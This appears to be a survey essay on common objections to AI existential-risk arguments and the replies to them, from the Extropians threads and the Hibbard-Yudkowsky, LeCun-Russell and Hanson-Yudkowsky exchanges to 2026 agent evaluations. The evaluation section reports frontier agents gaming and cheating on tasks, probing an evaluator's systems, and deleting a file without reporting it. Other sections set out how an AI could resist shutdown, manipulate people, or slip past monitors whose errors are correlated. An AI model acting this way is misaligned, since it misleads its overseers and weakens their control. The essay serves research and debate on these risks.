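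Michael Lorrey expected any superintelligence to be curious, as humans, dolphins and apes are. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, replied that these are all evolved organisms. This is an objection to step 2, because their shared evolutionary history could explain their curiosity just as well as their intelligence does. Jon Reeves said that most sapient beings value diversity. Yudkowsky replied that "most sapients" could only mean most humans, and that most humans don't value diversity. This is an objection to step 1. He then asked how a wish for diversity would get into an arbitrary piece of source code.

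Jason Joel Thompson raised the opposite worry. He asked whether a superior intelligence would detect and "route around" anything that limited its efficacy, presumably including an instruction to be friendly. Yudkowsky replied that Thompson was confusing supergoals with subgoals. An agent wants a supergoal, or final goal, for its own sake and a subgoal only as a means. He thought people could give a very intelligent AI its final goals but could not tell it how to achieve them.

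Whether something limits an agent's effectiveness depends on the agent's goal. A chess player works around a blocked pawn because it stands in the way of winning, but does not work around the aim of winning. Similarly, an AI whose final goal was to be friendly would have no reason to work around friendliness, while an AI with some other final goal, and friendliness added as a restriction, might have one. Thompson and the optimists both assumed that intelligence supplies goals of its own, an assumption Yudkowsky rejected.

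The opposing view is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis in 2012. The usual argument for it starts by defining intelligence as skill at finding means to ends. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and picks the one with the highest score. If someone reverses the sign of the score, the same program searches just as skilfully for ways to lose.

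One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become good. This would follow if moral truths exist and nobody can fully understand them without being moved to act on them. Both conditions are controversial, and the second is harder to believe of a machine, since many intelligent people seem to know that something is wrong and do it anyway.

The orthogonality thesis is also weaker than both sides sometimes assume. It is about which minds are possible, and does not establish that any particular AI will have bad goals, or even that bad goals are likely. Critics often object, correctly, that nobody picks an AI at random from all possible minds. Companies train AI on human writing and reward it for behaviour that people like, which surely makes some goals much more probable than others. The thesis implies only that intelligence alone does not guarantee a safe AI.

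### "It would understand what we meant"

In the same thread, Yudkowsky said an AI would be friendly to humans because its programmers would have given it that goal. By 2006 he was arguing that giving an AI that goal was the hard part, and he cited Bill Hibbard as someone who had underestimated the problem.

Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed in 2001 that superintelligent machines should learn by reinforcement, in which a system becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. The reward would be human happiness, which the machine would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether such a machine might cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

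Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. His objection can be set out in four steps:

1. An AI capable of causing a catastrophe would be extremely intelligent.
2. An extremely intelligent AI would understand what people meant.
3. An AI that understood what people meant would do it.
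4. So an AI capable of causing a catastrophe would not cause one by following its instructions in a way nobody meant.

Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence could tell smiling people from tiny smiley faces, but he argued that the problem was how it would classify them (exchange quoted in Hibbard 2006, *Re: Two draft papers*). Suppose its training examples are three pictures of smiling people marked as good and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked as bad. The rules "smiling people are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit all fifteen. When the AI later sees a tiny smiley face, it can tell that the face is not a person, but nothing in the picture shows which rule its trainers had in mind. More intelligence does not help, because the missing information is about the trainers' wishes. The reply therefore disputes step 3, since an AI can know everything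 about what people meant and still act on the other rule.

Hibbard answered that people constantly rely on shared classifications, and that everyone agrees a smiley face is not a human. He argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn this consensus. He had already given up the idea of fixing in advance how an AI recognizes happiness, and had proposed in a 2004 paper that the AI keep learning to recognize it. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, because an AI rewarded for signs of human agreement might fill the world with tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!"

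Hibbard and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Large language models have learned human categories very well, and any leading model could explain why a galaxy full of smiley faces isn't what Hibbard wanted. This supports step 2. But such an explanation is evidence of what a model knows, and step 3 is about what it does. The two also agreed on a small point, which is rare in this debate. Yudkowsky suggested that Hibbard write that an AI would classify people as humans do, instead of writing that it would "recognize" them accurately, and Hibbard accepted that the wording was better.

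The psychologist Steven Pinker later repeated Hibbard's objection, using the same example, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He calls the smiley-face story and others like it self-refuting because they involve an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains and yet "so imbecilic" that it makes elementary mistakes about what people want. He adds that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. But an AI can balance only the goals it has, and the dispute is over whether human welfare will be among them.

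Pinker's essay, though skeptical of AI risk, also states the orthogonality thesis concisely: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He uses this point against the assumption that a superintelligent machine would want to conquer the world, but it applies equally to the assumption that the machine would want to do what people meant.

### "Nobody gave it a drive to dominate"

Pinker's explanation for human ambition is evolution. Natural selection is a competition, so human brains combine reasoning with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, drew the conclusion that AI, which never had to evolve, has no survival instinct and so no impulse to dominate. Yann LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Facebook. Step by step:

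1. The drives to survive and dominate are products of evolution.
2. AI is a product of design.
3. So AI will lack these drives unless its designers put them in, which would be stupid.
4. An AI without these drives will not resist people or try to take control.

Reeves raised an early, related objection in the Extropians thread, asking what motive a superintelligence could have for exterminating billions of people. Yudkowsky answered that it would have none, but he feared that it would see no particular difference between people and other matter, and use them "for spare parts".

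Step 2 is less secure than it was, because companies now use reinforcement learning to train their most capable models. Hibbard regarded evolution as a case of reinforcement learning, with survival and reproduction as the reward. Engineers choose the reward, so they do not have to reward dominance. But they select for results instead of writing the behaviour themselves, so training is a little more like breeding than LeCun's contrast suggests.

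The main reply uses the idea of instrumental convergence to dispute step 4. The standard example comes from a Facebook exchange that followed LeCun's article and is preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In that exchange, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee.

Suppose a robot scores 1 if it delivers coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and a person nearby has a 1 percent chance of switching it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99 if it sets out at once and 1 if it first presses a button that disables the person. A robot that always chooses the action with the highest expected score will press the button, though it feels no hatred and has no instinct for survival. It would still press the button if the chance of being switched off were one in a million.

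The robot's choice is the same if its goal is a stock-market profit or a cure for a disease instead of coffee. The comparison is still between 0.99 and 1, so the robot still presses the button. Different goals converge on the same means because an agent can get more of almost anything if it stays in operation or acquires money, computing power or access to other systems.

LeCun replied that people would be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, like building cars without brakes. In the example, a safeguard could be a penalty of 0.02 for disabling a person. Pressing the button would then score 0.98, so the robot would leave the person alone. Zador argued that the threat of retaliation would have a similar effect. A 2 percent chance that other people would stop the robot afterwards would also bring the score down to 0.98.

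But a penalty covers only what the designers thought of. If the robot can lock the person out of the room without being penalized, it locks the door and scores 1. Zador had suggested something similar himself, saying that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch and would not need to kill anybody. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wanted to avoid.

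Instrumental convergence does not establish that real AI systems will behave like the coffee robot. The robot in the example compares all its options by their expected score and takes its own shutdown into account. LeCun said in 2019 that essentially no AI system worked this way, because engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then did their tasks without regard to the objective. That is harder to say of today's agents, which make and revise plans, though it is still unclear whether they have goals in the sense the example requires. Convergence also has limits in theory. LeCun noted that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, so a short task gives it only a short-lived motive for self-preservation. Even while that motive lasts, the robot may be unable to prevent its shutdown.

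Later in his exchange with Russell, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because intelligent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. LeCun considered the story unremarkable, since the company had noticed bad effects and corrected them. He suggested that they probably agreed that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective and that people must be able to update objectives. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective that could not be changed.

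By then LeCun had more or less granted P2 and was disputing P3, arguing that people would fix the problem in time. His articles and interviews still began with the argument that machines lack a survival instinct. Someone who reads only those will answer with the coffee robot and restart an argument that LeCun and Russell had already moved past. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, wondered whether some of the disagreement came from different tolerances for risk. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, and Russell might not be.

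### What models do when people tell them not to

For most of this history nobody could test P2, because no machine was capable enough to pursue an unintended aim more than trivially. By 2026 several groups were measuring how often AI agents break rules to complete a task. In one form of this, which developers call reward hacking, the system finds a way to score well without doing the job.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found that every model it tested for cheating sometimes tried to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rate was 9.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4,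 over 475 runs each. In one exercise that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems.

Explicit instructions against cheating reduce it overall but do not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without such instructions, the models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs. A prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced the rate to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more after anti-cheating instructions.

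In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for more ordinary work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. In one case that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes, an agent with the job of freeing up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The differences between models were enormous:

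| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

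These results count against the idea that greater intelligence brings better values, because AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. They also count against step 3 of Hibbard's argument. In some runs a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, so understanding the rule was not enough to make it comply. The evidence against LeCun and Zador's objection is weaker, because the models were trying to finish their tasks, and only the attempt to get into the institute's systems looks much like seeking power as a means, on a very small scale.

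Someone who already accepts P2 sees Wiener's warning come true in these tests. Developers wanted the work done but rewarded a score, so they got systems that pursue the score. On this view, small offences are a sign of what more capable systems will do, as in Cawley's (2026) headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways.

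A skeptic can read the same table as evidence of an engineering problem. If one company's model cheats in 0.8 percent of runs and another's in 62.8 percent, the rate depends on how the models are trained, and companies that try can lower it. AISI agrees that training matters a great deal, and its use of the word "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply intent to deceive. It found that models often described what they had done as allowed, and it thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. None of this requires a machine with a will of its own, as Samuel would have pointed out.

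Both readings fit the figures because the two sides disagree about how much harm a bad run could do, which the figures do not measure. At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that does a million jobs cheats in 8,000 of them. If the worst outcome is a deleted file, companies can treat this as a defect rate, which they know how to tolerate and reduce. If a single bad run could do irreversible harm, 8,000 is far too many. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether people would catch the bad run in time.

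## Objections that people will stay in control

Many critics accept that AI may sometimes pursue the wrong aims but reject P3 because they expect people to stop it in time. Others think that even an AI nobody stopped could not do permanent damage on the scale of P4. These critics point to an off switch, other AIs, the gradual pace of progress and the difficulty of killing eight billion people. Whether their objections succeed depends largely on how suddenly AI becomes powerful.

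### "We can switch it off"

In a 1951 radio talk, Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species should still feel greatly humbled. By 1970, Good was already answering people who offered the off switch as a reason not to worry. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump making the same objection, that we "always have something to stop them".

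The objection that people can switch AI off has changed less than the switch itself. Turing was thinking of a single computer with a single power supply. RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) quotes the computer security researcher Nicolas Papernot, who defines a kill switch as the ability to interrupt what an AI agent is doing. Whoever deployed the agent can do this by cutting off its access to computing, as long as they know which agent to stop and still control the machines it runs on. Williams (2025), in *If AI attempts to take over world*, argued that AI is spread across huge data centres and that it is already too late to simply unplug it.

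A switch defeats P3 only if somebody notices the problem, somebody with authority decides to act, and the switch reaches every copy before the damage is done. Most of these conditions depend on people. Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that experts were still considering in September 2026 what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government had rejected calls for one. A switch in one country also cannot stop AI running in another, which is the worry in Hale's title.

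According to the instrumental convergence argument, an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being shut down, and it might find manipulating people easier than tampering with wiring. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects AI to become steadily better at persuasion. Isolating an AI also makes it hard to use. In *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, a message to the Extropians list, Leitl (2000) compared the AI to a prisoner in a salt mine who would vanish and start a devastating civil war if he touched one grain of salt. The guards could keep him away from salt, but then he couldn't work in the mine.

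LeCun's answer, in his 2019 exchange with Russell, was that even a superintelligent machine is a physical object whose size and needs leave it open to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one. This is a good point about today's AI, which runs in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. It is weaker if people come to depend on the AI, because nobody wants to cut the power to a system that runs the hospitals and the banks, even if the off switch works. Years of successful use could therefore make people more reluctant to shut the system down.

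Some people give up this objection, but newcomers raise it again. In *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, a forum thread that collects the best arguments against AI risk, one commenter recalled that he would once have said "just pull the plug out" but was now a little more convinced of the threat.

### "Good AIs will stop the bad ones"

Leitl was answering another subscriber, J. R. Molloy, on 7 September 2000. Molloy wanted to build millions of AIs and have some of them police the rest, with a few psychologists and executioners among them. Only above-average supervisors would reproduce, and the best would become governors. He thought the best insurance against one mad scientist was to have thousands of responsible scientists building millions of AIs. He expected many superintelligences to deter fanatics from starting a world war, as nuclear weapons had.

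Leitl did not think numbers would help if a single failure could be fatal. When Molloy pointed out that dog bites almost never kill anyone, Leitl asked him to imagine that one bite killed everybody. Responsible scientists didn't reassure him either, because he expected at least ten lunatics in every thousand. His main argument was that one AI would start improving itself before the others and quickly pull ahead. Even if a billion AIs could each enter a runaway loop of self-improvement, he thought the chance that they would all start in the same minute was negligible, and a mind running a million times faster than a person's would have almost 3,000 years to think in a single day. If the AIs did keep one another stable, Leitl still expected people to die out as a side effect of the AIs' activities.

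LeCun first suggested a similar plan half-jokingly, in a Facebook post labelled as not really serious and quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016). He proposed to meet a malevolent general AI with a narrow AI built only to destroy it. He argued that with equal computing power the narrow AI would win, because its opponent would also have to spend effort on taking over the world. Muehlhauser did not treat the plan as serious and replied only to the rest of the post. By 2019 LeCun was making the same argument to Russell without calling it unserious. In a 2024 interview with TIME, he said that if an AI behaved badly, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as societies have police and armies. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), the technology journalist Carl Franzen still relied on the idea, counting "other comparably powerful, human-aligned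 AIs" among the tools people would have for fighting back.

Molloy and LeCun both reject P3 on the ground that well-behaved AIs will overpower badly behaved ones, and both compare the good AIs to police, so the objection has recurred in the strict sense. But they have different reasons for expecting the good AIs to be good. Molloy trusted intelligence itself, because he believed that criminals are nearly always of average intelligence or below and that stupidity causes most of the world's problems. LeCun thinks intelligence has nothing to do with the wish to dominate, and he relies on designers to set the right goals. He also adds two arguments, that a specialist beats a generalist and that releasing AI openly lets the good guys advance quickly and keeps the bad guys behind.

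TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would not have in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that plenty of Americans own extremely powerful weapons. "And that's going well?" asked the interviewer. An explainer, *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, gives two conditions for such a defence to work. People would have to know how to make the defending AI reliably good, which they don't yet. The defending AI would also have to keep a strong advantage over every bad AI, which may be impossible if attack is easier than defence, just as infecting people may be easier than curing them.

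Supporters of having AIs police one another can answer that no single monitor has to be reliable. If ten monitors each miss one dangerous act in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all ten will miss only one such act in ten billion. But if the ten are copies of one model, or were trained on much the same data, they may miss the same acts, and ten monitors would then catch few more than one would.

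A commenter in the *Steelmaning* thread argued that civilisation endures even though sociopaths exist. It endures partly because no sociopath has ever been far more capable than everybody else combined. Another commenter replied that nobody could safely raise a human who could increase their own powers exponentially and live independently of society. AIs can therefore keep one another in check only if their capabilities stay roughly equal.

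### "Problems will appear gradually, and people will fix them"

Molloy answered Leitl's worry about speed by saying that he expected evolution to adjust the machines' behaviour as AI went from dog level to human level, however long that took. LeCun made a current version of this objection in Seoul in October 2026, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that AI evolves gradually in many separate fields, so no AI with superhuman powers can suddenly appear and rule over people. He thought that with suitable standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. In 2019, he had told Russell that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts, and that there would be mistakes with AI too.

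When AI agents got out of their test environments in 2026, LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable" and blamed poor design and oversight (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). If he is right, the incidents fit the normal course of engineering, in which a failure happens while the stakes are fairly low and people repair the fault.

Trial and error works only on errors that people notice and survive. After a jetliner crashes, investigators are still alive to study the wreck. Repairs can also train a system to behave in the wrong way. Dev Nag, who founded an AI company, told Williams that building shutdown mechanisms into AI systems teaches the systems to resist them, as a virus mutates against a vaccine. That is probably too strong as a general rule, but repeated testing and repair do leave the faults that the tests don't detect.

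A gradualist can reply that AIs that hide their faults badly will come before AIs that hide them well, so people will catch the clumsy attempts and learn to look for better ones. This reply is reasonable if each new system is only a little more capable than the last.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky predicted

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about the size of those steps in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" means a sudden leap in an AI's ability.

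Yudkowsky expected that at some point an AI would improve itself, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, until it was far smarter than anything else. In the simplest version of this scenario, a "brain in a box in a basement" overtakes the rest of the world.

Hanson replied by imagining a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse most of them had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became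 radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that an economy with machine minds in it would grow much faster than today's. Hanson thought the AIs, their owners and the economy around them would advance rapidly together, while Yudkowsky thought one AI would get far ahead of everyone else.

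They also agreed on much of what would decide the matter. Hanson listed factors that let the best competitor pull away from its rivals, such as a design whose quality depends on a few crucial choices, and factors that keep competitors close, such as information leaks and shared standards. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added several of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the advantages of earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

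### How the predictions have held up

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a forum post from 2023, compares the two men's predictions with later events and gives Hanson a slight lead. The picture in 2026 is similar:

| Question | Yudkowsky in the debate | Hanson in the debate | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many new insights does AI need? | About ten, perhaps only one or two big ones | Mostly a great many small ones | Leans towards Hanson |
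| Which matters more, algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and stored knowledge | Favours Hanson |
| Can projects use one another's improvements? | Only with difficulty | Yes, as designs converge | Favours Hanson |
| Does AI need what people already know? | Not much, with the right design | Yes, a great deal | Leans towards Hanson |
| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Favours Yudkowsky |
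| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts that people enter by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Favours Yudkowsky |
| Will one project pull far ahead once AI improves itself? | Yes | No | Untested |

How much computing power AI needs is the question that matters most for control. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. If so, a dangerous AI could be anywhere, and nobody would know which computer to turn off. But the current boom began in 2012, when researchers ran neural networks, an old method, on graphics chips that let them make the networks far bigger. Companies have kept adding computing power ever since. The leading systems therefore sit in places that governments can find, which supports the off-switch objection more than anything its supporters have said.

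Designs also converged, as Hanson predicted. Most leading systems use one kind of neural network, the transformer, so an improvement in one project can often help its rivals. But the cost of computing has still concentrated AI. In a 2026 speech to a United Nations conference, LeCun complained that a handful of companies produce the systems that increasingly supply people's information (transcribed in Belshaw 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). Hanson had listed unequal resources as a factor. He seems to have been right that a small team with a clever idea would not get far ahead of everyone else, but that doesn't mean power over AI is widely spread.

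Yudkowsky and Hanson can each point to evidence about how much AI needs human knowledge. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as a victory. Hanson considered it weak evidence because he had always accepted that narrow tools could do without such knowledge. Later language models, which are much closer to the general AI the two were arguing about, learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

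Nobody has yet tested the central prediction, which concerns what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI. LeCun said in the same speech that self-improvement works in hardly any fields except coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The exception for coding makes this less reassuring than he intended, because coding is a large part of AI research. Yudkowsky said only that the leap would come "at some point", so eighteen years without one do not refute him, though they do undermine several of his reasons for expecting it.

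The main advocate of the gradualist position has also changed. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson's position lost some of its relevance as machine learning outpaced research on copying brains. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended gradualism in a 2018 essay that revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

If sudden progress is what makes control difficult, people could try to slow it down. In 2001, Leitl asked the Extropians to hold off until they were ready. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Keeping AI at bay* with a hypothetical comparison. Going ahead carries a 20 percent risk of existential catastrophe. Trying to stop has a 1 percent chance of removing the risk and a 99 percent chance of raising it to 60 percent, because rogue groups would build the technology in secret. The risk from trying to stop is therefore 59.4 percent,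 almost three times as high. This conclusion depends entirely on numbers that nobody had measured. Yudkowsky later called for international law to ban very large clusters of AI chips.

### "Killing everyone is too hard"

Leitl made an early version of this objection, despite his alarm. When Molloy mentioned nuclear weapons, Leitl answered that even a global nuclear war would not wipe out humanity. He thought engineered diseases could kill billions of people, "but not every single one of them". LeCun told Russell in 2019 that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be explicitly designed as one. Citing a RAND Corporation study, he told TIME that AI did not help people who wanted to make biological weapons, though he called future systems "a different story".

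Leitl drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Bombs and germs have no plans, so people who survive the first blow can hide, recover and rebuild. A superintelligence could keep acting against the survivors. It would not have to hunt them down if its ordinary activities made the planet unlivable, as people destroy anthills when they build a road.

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because people run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines. LeCun pointed out in his United Nations speech that AI can pass the bar exam but there are still no domestic robots. This objection is strong as long as AI depends on people for physical work, but that may change, because several companies, including LeCun's own, are trying to build AI that can handle the physical world.

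The objection also covers only the half of P4 that concerns extinction. Billions of people could survive but permanently lose their prospects, for instance if machines no longer let them decide anything important. Showing that extinction is very unlikely does not establish that this outcome is too. People who warn the public about AI add to the confusion between the two, since they usually say that AI could kill everyone.

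### How one objection leads to another

People who call progress gradual usually mean both that AI will improve slowly enough for them to react and that no system will get far ahead of the rest. Off switches depend mostly on the first claim, and AIs keeping each other in check depends mostly on the second. Hanson's forecast shows that one claim can be true without the other. If the whole economy took off together, police AIs might keep up with criminal ones while the people in charge of the off switches fell too far behind to react. If one system took off alone, neither people nor police AIs could keep up, and the system would have a better chance of replacing the human workers it depends on before anyone could respond.

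The safeguards all depend on progress being gradual, so together they offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose an off switch, rival AIs and the difficulty of killing everyone each have a 30 percent chance of failing as safeguards. If the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be only 2.7 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance of sudden progress, and each safeguard has an 80 percent chance of failing if progress is sudden and a 17.5 percent chance if it is gradual. Each still has a 30 percent chance of failing overall, but the chance of all three failing is now nearly 11 percent, even if their failures are otherwise unrelated.

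With these invented numbers, all three safeguards fail together about half a percent of the time if progress is gradual and about 51 percent if it is sudden. Two people who agree about every safeguard but disagree about the speed of progress can therefore differ by a factor of about a hundred in their estimates of the danger. This also helps explain why each side finds the other unreasonable.

The assumption these objections share usually comes up last in conversation. When TIME's interviewer asked LeCun why he found existential risk preposterous, he first argued that intelligent systems don't want control. The interviewer asked about a person who programs an AI to dominate, and LeCun answered that good AIs would take down the bad ones. The interviewer questioned his comparison of good AIs to the police, and after they discussed American gun ownership, LeCun said that none of this would "happen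 in one day". That was the subject of the 2008 debate, but the interviewer didn't pursue it and asked a final question about Meta's next model.

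## Objections about priorities and motives

People who reject P5, the claim that AI risk deserves serious attention now, usually argue that worrying about a future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Two other common objections are about the people who worry, and claim that their concern is a religious belief or that they are selling something.

Dale Carrico, a lecturer in rhetoric, made versions of all three objections in the blog post *Still More on Superlativity* (2007) and the comments below it, eight years before OpenAI was founded. He complained that "superlative" talk about superintelligence focused people's attention on an imaginary far future, met religious needs and supported corporate and military power.

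### "It distracts from harm AI does now"

The editors of *Nature* took up the first complaint in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Lennard made it again in September 2026. All three reject P5 for the same reason, so the objection has recurred in the strict sense.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction objection in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer attention towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts people from present harms.

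Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first step. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings do. California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. The second step fails if attention to one danger spreads to others. They accept some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

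Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Depending on the experiment, they then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how much it would matter.

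The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment and did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

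This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't crowd present harms out of people's minds, but much weaker evidence about budgets and legislation. The participants were answering a survey about a few headlines, and they could give every danger the highest rating. Parliaments have limited time and ministries have limited money, so they can't spend the same hours or funds on two dangers. Officials could cut their work on biased software without any change in public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats funding and regulators' attention as open questions. To answer them, researchers would have to compare budgets, staff and bills before and after existential risk became a popular subject, and estimate what governments would have done if it hadn't.

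Warnings about extinction may not even be a very effective distraction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that such warnings have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs or mental health.

Whether attention to a danger counts as a distraction also depends on how real the danger is. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, first called it "very unlikely and speculative" that AI would destroy humanity, then said that the idea takes attention from more important things. Proof that budgets for present harms have not fallen would not address her main objection, which is that the danger is unlikely.

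People who agree about the odds can still disagree about whose suffering should come first, and no experiment could settle that disagreement. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that wealthy people in the global North try to reduce future suffering but ignore suffering already happening elsewhere.

The standard reply is that the two kinds of work help each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a 2021 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, one reader says that fixing today's problems will certainly teach people something about the long-term threat, while work on the long-term threat may not help with today's problems. If so, the reply also supports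 the objection, because today's problems should come first. Alexander largely agrees that the work is complementary, but he would rather study small versions of future problems now than wait for full-sized ones that can "poke back".

A related objection is that P5 calls for no special effort, because AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as recklessness and greed, which people already have good reasons to guard against. Swoboda and colleagues answer that finding out which failings matter most may require studying the catastrophe.

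### "It is religion or science fiction"

Carrico used "superlative" to describe talk that treats technology as having a kind of autonomy and a sublime significance. He thought such talk borrowed religious imagery and encouraged groupthink and a craving for authority. He compared people who calculated the odds of superintelligence to monks debating how many angels can perch on a pinhead. In his view, such people may be brilliant, but outsiders can judge what they are doing without joining them.

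One of his readers, Nick Tarleton, granted that sounding religious is usually a bad sign, but replied that a claim can sound religious and still be true. Whether a small group could build a powerful AI is largely a technical question, whatever the psychology of the people who ask it. Another reader pointed out that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics from similar motives.

A commenter named James made a better argument for Carrico's side. He said that the movement had not convinced the wider intellectual world, and that its members shouted down outside experts who tried to argue with them. That was a fair reason for doubt in 2007, but it became much weaker in 2023, when leading AI scientists signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

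The objection that AI risk arguments resemble religion is harder to answer with evidence, and critics still make it. In 2023 the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, published by Tech Policy Press, an artist describes policy meetings where people apologise for seeming skeptical, and takes this as a sign of "collective faith".

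Some believers invite the comparison. Another of Alexander's readers described several conversations with people who implied that AGI was very risky and likely to come soon. When he said they vastly overstated this, they answered that even a small probability would justify studying the risk. He agreed, and they went back to talking about their programming experiments as if they were working on a cancer vaccine.

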